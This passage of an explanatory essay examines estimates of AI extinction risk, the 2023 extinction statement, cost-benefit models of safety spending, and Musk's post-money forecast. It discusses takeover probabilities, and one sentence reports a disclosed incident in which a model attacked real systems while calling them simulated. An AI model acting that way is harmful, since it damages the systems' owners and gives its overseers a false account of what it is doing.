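Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The most worried respondents, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, so the link between worry and knowledge doesn't show that reading more would make sceptics more worried. The sample also had only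 about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field had joined.

### People who already take the danger seriously

People who work on the subject or have a particular interest in it give much higher estimates. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential security, and 59 of them agreed to let the organisers share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

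The organisers warned that a group working on existential risk probably leans towards concern. One critic said that they had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had then given them essays by prominent members of the same circle. The organisers accepted part of this but doubted that the essays had changed many answers. The respondents' comments show how much the wording matters even in a like-minded group. One respondent, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

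A month later, Harvard University held a public talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the talk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the general question from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event and between 60% and 80% after it.

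The change in the median overstates the talk's effect. People chose from seven bands, and the median can shift by 20 points when a few of them move up one band. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The bands may also have raised the estimates from the start. Everything under 5% shared a single band labelled "very unlikely or impossible", while a person with no firm view could settle on the middle band, "roughly a coin flip".

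Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. An hour of discussion can therefore change a newcomer's estimate a good deal, which suggests that the estimate was not very firm. The speaker, who argued for a high risk, was also one of the two people who ran the study, so the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

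### What language models answer

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He also asked each model for a range and the most likely cause. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

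The models learned from much the same human writing, which probably includes the AI Impacts survey and the news stories about it, so their answers should not count as 241 more expert opinions. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how their models answer sensitive questions. The close agreement among the models is what we would expect if they were averaging what people have written.

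However, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Kauk says the better models' answers may partly reflect information about their own abilities, but the results don't show this, and price is a rough guide to ability. He suggests training a model without the published estimates and then asking it for one. Until someone does that, the 10% is best read as a summary of the human debate. A person who asks a chatbot about the risk will probably hear a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers.

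### The people whose figures make the news

Individual estimates get more attention than surveys, though each is only one person's answer. Fortune set three beside Ibrahim's. The oldest is from Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He gave no probability or date, so his warning is closer in that respect to Ibrahim's "not zero" than to the percentages quoted alongside it, though he stated the outcome clearly.

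On BBC radio in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. He had also said that year that his own view was above 50%, and that he gave the lower range to account for other people's opinions. This is reasonable, since well-informed colleagues who disagree may have seen something he missed. But his published figure already includes part of the survey opinion, so averaging it with the surveys counts some people twice.

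Dario Amodei gave his 25% figure, which covers more than extinction, at an Axios event in September 2025. In 2023 he had given a range of 10% to 25%. He may have become more worried since then, or he may just have stopped giving a range.

In November 2026, after Ibrahim's interview, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

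Christiano gave no percentage this time, but he had published several in April 2023. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. A journalist could have reported any of the three as his p(doom), but none is the probability of extinction. "High risk" may mean more than 22% or about the same, so the deadline is the only clear change from his earlier estimates.

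Deadlines are easy to overlook, and they can matter more than the percentage. If p is the risk over 30 years and the danger is the same every year, the risk over t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(t/30)

If the risk were constant, Hinton's 10% to 20% over 30 years would mean roughly 1% to 2% over three years and 30% to 52% over a century. The danger from AI is unlikely to be so steady. It may be small until very capable systems arrive and then rise sharply, in which case most of the 30-year risk could fall within a few years. Christiano's warning is consistent with Hinton's range only if the risk is concentrated in roughly this way, or if most takeovers would leave people alive.

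### An example with five answers

These are the main results side by side:

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
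| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | As for AI researchers, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40% to 60% |
| Language models | November 2026 | As for AI researchers | 10% |

A headline could correctly report either the median or the mean of a set of estimates, and the two can differ widely. If five researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2% (81 ÷ 5). The general question in the AI Impacts survey had the same median and mean.

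If the most worried of the five moved from 55% to 95%, the median would stay at 5% and the mean would rise to 24.2%. The median is therefore safer when some answers may be careless or wild. But if we give each of the five an equal chance of being right, our own credence should be the mean. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for four answers is the fourth root of their product. For the four answers above zero it is about 8.6%. Including the fifth person makes it 0, because multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other answers are. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence of 0.

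If the person at 0% finds the subject silly and deletes the invitation, the median of the remaining four answers is 12.5% and the mean is about 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Asking about a different outcome has a larger effect. Suppose all five people reply, and each thinks everyone would die in one in five of these bad futures. Their probabilities of extinction are then 0%, 0.2%, 1%, 4% and 11%, with a median of 1%. If each also thinks half of this risk comes after 2100, the median for extinction by 2100 is 0.5%. The same five people can therefore produce a headline figure of 0.5%, 5%, 12.5% or 20%.

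The superforecasters' 0.38% and the researchers' 5% may be closer than they look, because the researchers had no deadline and could count disempowerment. Wording can't explain the gap between superforecasters and specialists inside the tournament, because both groups forecast the same outcome by the same date.

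## The statement she signed, and how much weight the risk deserves

In May 2023, Ibrahim joined hundreds of researchers and executives in calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. That was a stronger claim than the one she made in her interview with Fortune, because a risk can be above zero and still not be worth anyone's time.

### The sentence and its readers

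The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories want the work of preventing human extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they name pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks.

More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three leading AI companies. Ibrahim signed as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. The organisers listed her under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists", along with Bill Gates and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders of Meta had signed. LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research at the time,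 was one of those who did not sign.

The statement is 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific dangers or remedies. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him as saying that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". An open letter in March 2023 had proposed a remedy, a six-month pause on the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading laboratories. Leaving policy out of the 22-word statement probably made it much easier for competing executives to sign.

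A signature reveals little about what the signatory believes or wants, because the statement contains no probability, date or policy. A person could sign it believing that extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance this century or a 50% chance this decade, and could favour a ban on large models or only more research. The statement does presuppose that there is a risk and that people can reduce it.

"Alongside" also doesn't mean "equal to". A hospital can make infections a priority alongside heart attacks without believing that they kill as many patients. Journalists nevertheless read the sentence as a ranking. Royle wrote in 2026 that the signatories wanted the risk treated "as seriously as nuclear war". Fortune's headline on the day, for *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023), described the risk as "on par with" pandemics and nuclear warfare, and Roose used nearly the same phrase.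 The organisers had made a similar comparison in the headline of their own press release, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The stronger reading is not absurd. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill a billion people, its expected death toll (deaths multiplied by probability) is 10 million. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so a 0.125% chance of extinction from AI would give the same figure. Someone could therefore consider the two dangers equally serious while believing that extinction from AI is one-eighth as likely as nuclear war.

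### From "not zero" to "priority"

The usual argument for making AI risk a priority needs three claims:

1. Human extinction would be an enormous loss.
2. The chance of AI causing it is not negligible.
3. People can reduce that chance at a cost worth paying.

Hardly anyone disputes the size of the loss. But "not zero" doesn't establish that the chance is more than negligible, as the three speakers who might all have given Ibrahim's answer show. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is:

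| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Cost of the programme per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1.25 billion |

A 0.1% chance of extinction, the middle row, amounts to slightly more expected deaths than the roughly 7 million from Covid-19. American government agencies typically approve safety measures that cost up to about $10 million for each life saved. By that standard, the programme is a bargain in the first two rows and a terrible use of money in the third.

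The figure of 8 million expected deaths is an average over futures in which AI kills everyone and futures in which the extinction doesn't happen. Many people think the end of humanity would be worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because it would also prevent everything later generations might have done. Counting only the deaths is therefore a cautious way to make the argument.

By signing, Ibrahim committed herself to more than she told Fortune. If she thought the chance of extinction was 1 in 10 million, she would struggle to defend the word "priority" unless she gave great weight to people not yet born. Her signature suggests that in 2023 she put the risk well above that, but the organisers also described the statement as a way to open up discussion, and some people may have signed mainly for that reason. Her chief executive had also signed.

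In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues for acting on the risk without estimating its probability. He complains that many arguments for not worrying are the intuitions of people who feel certain there is no danger but offer no convincing chain of reasoning. He thinks decision theory, applied honestly to so much uncertainty, leads to the precautionary principle, which is roughly that people should guard against grave harm before it is proven. This is a good reply to someone who claims to know that AI is safe, but it helps less in choosing between the second and third rows of the table, because both are compatible with a lack of proof that AI is safe.

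### Putting a price on the risk

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, not the price of a particular person.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the American figure of $10 million to ask what it would be worth to avoid a disaster caused by AI. For a 1% risk of death, as Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates, the answer is:

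1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000. Avoiding a 0.1% risk would be worth $10,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home. He admits the analogy has many limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

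The calculation puts no value on future generations. That matters politically, because many people associate concern about extinction with longtermism, the view that our decisions today should give great weight to the enormous number of people who may live in the far future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt the longtermist argument, since it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

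But $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole 1% risk, and no known programme would do that. Jones's model includes a term for how well the spending works:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million has a V of about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum for η. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

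Jones's fuller calculations support spending more. In his main case, he assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages over 8%, and at least 1% is justified in most cases. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

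These answers look too high when checked against the paper's own dollar figures. In the main case, spending a year's output, $85,000 a person, would lower the risk by a quarter of one percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Yet spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. The model in this March 2025 draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of safety spending about tenfold. With matching units, the quick estimate of 1.8% becomes roughly 0.18%, or about $150 a year for each American.

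That would still be about $50 billion a year for the United States, and safety work could be far more effective than Jones assumes. If a programme costing $85 a person removed one hundredth of a 1% risk, the benefit would be worth $1,000 a person. But it is hard to find out whether any programme does this. The third claim in the argument, that people can reduce the risk at a cost worth paying, gets much less attention than the size of the risk, though the case for spending depends on it just as much.

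### Very small probabilities

Arguments that multiply a huge loss by a small chance can go badly wrong. In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a vast reward tomorrow. You think he is lying. But if you give him even a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth, he can make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive by promising ten trillion times what is in it, and he can raise the offer if you lower the chance.

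One reply is that a bigger promise is less believable, so the probability we assign to it should fall at least as fast as the reward rises. That may be true of muggers, but it is hard to say why it must be true in every case.

The argument about AI avoids the problem if it counts only people alive now. There are 8 billion of them, so a one in a trillion chance of extinction comes to 0.008 expected deaths, and nobody can raise that figure by claiming that more lives are at stake. Counting future people creates the problem. If a billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, 10¹⁶ people will live in that period. A one in a trillion chance that none of them will ever live comes to 10,000 expected lives lost. By this calculation, very far-fetched dangers would compete for money with real diseases.

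Some philosophers and mathematicians would ignore chances below a certain size. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Such a man doesn't worry about it, Buffon reasoned, so nobody needs to worry about anything less likely. By that standard we could ignore the risk of extinction from AI if it were 1 in 10 million, but not if it were 1 in 1,000.

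The size of a chance depends on how we divide it up, which is a problem for Buffon's rule. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 1 in 36 million per day, so a person who applied the rule every morning would never do anything about the risk. The rule also fails when many people each contribute a little. If a million people each reduce the risk by one in a billion, no single contribution seems to matter, but together they reduce it by a tenth of a percentage point.

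A risk that is "not zero" can't be enough to justify drastic action, because the chance that humanity will die out from *not* building advanced AI is also above zero. For example, a pandemic might kill everyone when AI could have found a treatment. If any chance above zero were enough, we would have to race to build AI and also refuse to build it. To choose between them, we need some idea of which danger is larger.

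### Growth against survival

Ibrahim told Royle that reducing the risks and making the most of the opportunity "go hand in hand". Often the same work does serve both aims. A model that does what its makers intended is more useful to a hospital, and testing that catches dangerous behaviour may also catch ordinary mistakes. Preventing a serious accident also protects useful products, because an accident could lead governments to ban them along with harmful ones.

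Jones had earlier studied a case in which they conflict. In the simplest model in his 2023 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The only choice is how long to run it. He calls the values for the risk "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

Society should keep the AI running until:

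v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and the paper takes average consumption to be about $40,000, so v is now roughly 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. Life is not yet valuable enough to stop. As people get richer v rises, because an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying, and at 10 they should switch the AI off.

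How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The results are very different:

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
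|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption alone can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. On Jones's figures for a γ of 2, present wellbeing is 6 units and the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth would add only one unit. The largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting for that gain is 1 in 7, since a 6 in 7 chance of 7 units is worth 6. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling. The 55-fold rise takes wellbeing from 6 units to 10, and people would accept up to a 40% chance of extinction to get it.

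If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below the present value of life, so society should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of γ. Two people could therefore agree that the odds are "not zero" and differ only on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, yet the one who thinks it is 1% would run the AI for 40 years and the other would never start it.

People with different incomes should disagree as well. Jones notes that a poor person has more to gain from growth and would rationally accept a bigger gamble than a rich one. On this model, the executives of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. But extinction would also kill people who hadn't accepted the gamble, and the model doesn't account for their consent.

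Jones finds that a higher γ calls for more caution, with one important exception. If AI cures diseases and lengthens lives, the benefit doesn't shrink the way the benefit of extra consumption does. A person with 40 years left who could have 80 would break even, in expected years of life, at a 50% chance of dying immediately. Ibrahim's favourite example of AI's promise is finding patterns that might help cure diseases. That kind of benefit can best justify taking risks, and delaying it would do the most harm.

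Suppose that advanced AI, once it arrives, would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it for a year to do more safety work would then cost 6 million lives. The delay would be worth it, counting only people alive now, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than:

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10, a year's delay would make up for the lives lost by waiting if it removed even a hundredth of the danger, which seems achievable. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the delay would have to remove three quarters of the danger. At 1 in 10 million, even removing all of it would not be enough. Most of the people AI would save are probably old, so counting years of life instead of lives would favour delay somewhat more. The delay would achieve less if a careless competitor went ahead.

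*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a commentary on Jones's paper, adds the option of pausing. Its original results were not optimal because of a coding error. In the corrected version, from August 2025, some pause is best under certain assumptions. So the two aims "go hand in hand" until more safety means less or later AI. Beyond that, Ibrahim would need at least a rough probability of extinction to say which aim should give way.

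### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Critics have suspected for years that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times (2023) recalled a column by Brian Merchant arguing that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman. An essay in Undark makes the same charge against AI scientists, who gain importance if the public believes their field could end the world.

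The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, has made the best-known version of this argument in 2026. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), an interview published on 1 October, she calls the claims of existential risk overblown. She says Musk, Altman and Amodei are marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She also accuses them of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

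Gebru had a recent example in the voluntary safety standards that Musk, Amodei, Pichai and other executives had signed at the White House two days earlier. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she discussed the costs of the AI boom with Duran (2026), who asks whether the talk of apocalypse is a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. She told him that the huge data centres the companies are building, which do serious environmental damage, aren't really necessary.

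A motive for making a claim reduces how much we can learn from hearing it, though it doesn't make the claim false. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence of danger, and we should look at the arguments and experiments instead. Ibrahim has a stake too, but her answer claimed so little that there isn't much to discount.

The marketing explanation is less convincing for people with nothing to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. Alex Turner is a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he told a summit on 23 October that there was a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, and he urged companies to slow down their largest training runs. He said, "It depends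 on what we do next," which is close to Ibrahim's view of the future, but he also gave a probability and a proposal.

Turner's estimate could still be far too high, and people who leave a company over safety are likely to be the most worried. But if he is wrong, salesmanship is a poor explanation for his error. It also doesn't explain why Meta's leaders didn't sign the statement in 2023. They may have disagreed about the danger or feared the rules that would follow.

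Gebru's complaint about regulation is stronger than her complaint about marketing, because it holds however large or small the risk is. In 2023 Altman supported government licences for the most advanced models, which could have kept smaller rivals out. Voluntary standards protect the big companies by leaving them to enforce their own promises, and people who believe in the danger have even more reason to object to such weak rules.

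The digital rights group Fight for the Future took this position after several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, argues that the industry can't regulate itself but that people should believe its warnings that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules that hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

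An AI system can be both faulty and dangerous. In the worst of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the model was capable enough to attack real systems but so unreliable that it kept describing them as simulated.

### Is it a distraction?

On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to the word "priority". They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In their view, AI was already doing harm and was sure to make inequality worse, and people using AI maliciously or recklessly would become dangerous long before an AI acting on its own. They told the signatories that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once, and that otherwise more urgent problems should come first.

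The dilemma overlooks that a danger can be some years away and still need attention now, because preventing it takes years. The objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, when Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet". Hassabis now thinks AGI could arrive by about 2030. But his estimate also makes the first half of their dilemma more awkward for the companies.

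Hendrycks had partly answered the objection in the press release. He said that societies had to deal with misinformation and malicious use, and also with the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. He added that pandemics had not been a public concern before Covid-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Hendrycks is not neutral either, because TIME reported that he became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI after it launched that July.

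Lazar and colleagues also wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and prepare for new ones, so they and Hendrycks are closer than their headlines suggest. They disagree about which danger should come first when money and political attention run short. Undark's essay questions whether money for extinction risk would achieve anything, and predicts vague white papers and workshops led by speculative philosophers. This challenges the claim that effort can reduce the risk, and only results can settle whether it does.

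Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms in three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms, which remained their greater concern.

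Unlike someone reading a few headlines, a legislature that spends an hour on one bill loses that hour for another. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) makes a version of the objection that no survey of the public could settle. He argues that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, which is that the American regulators who are supposed to protect the public no longer function. If he is right about the regulators, that is a reason to repair them first, but also to worry more about extinction, because regulators like these would have to enforce any law to prevent it.

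## The disagreement with Elon Musk about work and money

Fortune reported in a headline that Ibrahim "disagrees with Elon Musk's predictions", chiefly his claim that money will soon be irrelevant. Musk is describing what economists call a post-scarcity economy, in which goods become so cheap that work and wages stop mattering.

### What Musk predicted

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the forecast to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, which published *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) on 23 July, two weeks before Ibrahim's interview. When she asked how his companies would make money in ten years' time, he said, "Money won't matter in 2036."

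Musk thinks AI may exceed the combined intelligence of all people in about five years. Humanoid robots would then let it do physical work as well as office work. AI and robots together would supply more goods and services than anyone could consume, and since people want money only to buy these, they would no longer need it. Work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when the shop sells better ones. During the transition, the US Treasury would send people cheques, which Musk calls a "universal high income".

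Musk was predicting the end of money before he gave a date for it. He takes his picture of the future from the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines look after a society without money. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough". He may have chosen the year 2036 partly because Beddoes had begun by asking him to describe the world in ten years. By September he was saying that money might "not even matter", according to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*. Even in July he called abundance "the most likely outcome", barring a world war or a massive pandemic.

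Fortune set two other forecasts beside Musk's and made both sound firmer than they were. It wrote that Jeff Bezos expects millions of people to be living in space by 2045. *Amazon founder Jeff Bezos says ‘millions of people’ will be living in* (Royle, 2025) quotes him as saying he believes this will happen "in the next kind of couple of decades". Fortune also wrote that Altman says college graduates "will be" working in well-paid space jobs in less than ten years. But in The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), he said a graduate in 2035 "could very well be" leaving on a spaceship, then added, "Ten years feels very hard to imagine."

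### What Ibrahim disputes

Ibrahim's answer was "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like." In her printed remarks, she does not mention Musk, money or 2036, or call any forecast false. Royle presents her answer as a contrast with Musk, writing in a subheading that Ibrahim "says nobody actually knows that either" and commenting that she "isn't buying it". Less than three hours after Fortune published, Oral (2026) went further in the Turkish newspaper Dünya by describing her, in *Google DeepMind yöneticisini geceleri uyutmayan iki yapay zekâ sorunu*, as objecting to Musk's account of work and money in 2036.

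Ibrahim's remark is compatible with thinking that abundance by 2036 has a 5% or a 40% chance. Similarly, a person can doubt that anyone knows who will win next year's election without believing that the favourite will lose. Her remark conflicts with Musk's view only if he claims to know. She and Altman seem to agree on whether people can see ten years ahead, though Fortune put them on opposite sides.

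She also shifted the discussion from what the future will be to "how we get to a future". Musk's more sympathetic critics have raised the same issue. Il Foglio (2026) objects that there is "no teleportation" between present-day capitalism and automated abundance. The investor Vinod Khosla wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Khosla thinks the technology could support everyone in comfort but could just as easily enrich a small elite. Beddoes also pressed Musk on the transition, suggesting that he was heading for a revolution. He agreed that it would be bumpy but proposed little beyond the cheques.

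### Musk's own odds of extinction

Musk is optimistic about AI, but he also sees a risk of catastrophe. In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*. That phrase could mean many things, but in March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him specifically how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Reilly, in *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, gives his answer as 20%, "maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years. On that estimate, there was up to a one in five chance that humanity would not survive to see the abundance predicted for 2036.

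Later in 2025, Musk put the chance of an "awesome" future at 80% or 90% and the chance of something like the Terminator films at about 10%, in a clip on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*. In September 2026 he gave China Media Group roughly the same odds, 90% good and 10% bad, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). On 2 December, Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reported him saying that there is always some risk of humanity nearly disappearing, whether from a natural disaster, a world war or AI.

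Beddoes reminded Musk of the 10% to 20% figure he had given Cruz and asked if he had changed his mind. Musk said he still saw a risk: "It's not zero." Ibrahim said the same words to Fortune. When Beddoes asked about the figure again, Musk talked about the heat death of the universe.

Musk and Ibrahim differ more clearly on what people can do about AI. Musk told Beddoes that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride". Ibrahim told Fortune that doing nothing is how we end up where we don't want to go. The contrast is only partial, because Musk also wants leading AI companies to have a week or two to test each other's new models before release.

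The future Musk considers good would trouble many people who worry about AI. When asked if humans would still be in control in ten years, he thought it unlikely and compared us to chimpanzees living alongside a much cleverer species. If we never regained control, that loss would count as disempowerment, which some people include in their P(doom).

### What would still cost money

Musk's claim about falling prices is easier to defend than his claim about money. Economists link the two with an identity:

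M × V = P × Y

Here M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year that people spend each dollar, P is the level of prices, and Y is the output of goods and services. In Musk's example, output rises by 1,000%, to 11 times its old level. If the government increased the money supply fivefold to pay for its cheques and V stayed the same, prices would fall by about 55%, to 5/11 of their old level.

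The Mises Institute points out in *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* that Musk leaves out the demand for money. If people kept less cash and spent each dollar twice as fast, prices would fall by only 9%. The institute promotes free markets and dislikes government cheques on principle, but its point about the demand for money is standard economics. It also asks why cheques would matter if money didn't, but acknowledges that Musk may intend them only for the transition.

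The larger problem is that falling prices make each dollar worth more. A person with $1,000 in a drawer could buy more with it every year. That is a reason to care less about earning another dollar, but money still matters as long as anything worth having has a price.

Some things would stay scarce even with plentiful robots. Robots can build houses, but they can't make more land in the middle of London. Energy and raw materials would remain limited, at least for a time. So would status goods, such as front-row seats at a World Cup final, which people value partly because few others can have them, and these would stay scarce however many robots there were.

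Take an imaginary household that spends $80,000 a year, and suppose robots cut the price of everything they can make or do by 95%:

| Yearly spending | Today | After robots cut prices | After households bid for scarce things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things robots can make or do | $60,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Land under the home | $10,000 | $10,000 | $38,500 |
| Energy and raw materials | $6,000 | $6,000 | $23,100 |
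| Status goods | $4,000 | $4,000 | $15,400 |
| Total | $80,000 | $23,000 | $80,000 |

The household could now buy everything it bought before for $23,000. If its income hadn't changed, it would have $57,000 left, but so would its neighbours, and they couldn't all move to the seafront. If everyone spent the whole surplus bidding for a fixed supply of scarce things, their price would rise almost fourfold, and each household would end up with the same land as before. A poorer household would still lose out on the best locations.

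The last column is an extreme case. People would spend some of the surplus on more robot-made goods, and robots could build taller blocks of flats and more power stations. Energy might eventually become cheap. But Musk told Beddoes that electricity and cooling currently hold back AI outside China slightly more than chips do, so households and data centres may bid against each other for power for years.

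Prices also guide production. A builder who can use steel or timber compares what each costs, and those costs reflect what other people would do with the materials. A superintelligent planner might manage without a market, but it would still have to work out prices, in the sense of how much timber was worth giving up for a tonne of steel.

### Wages when machines can do every job

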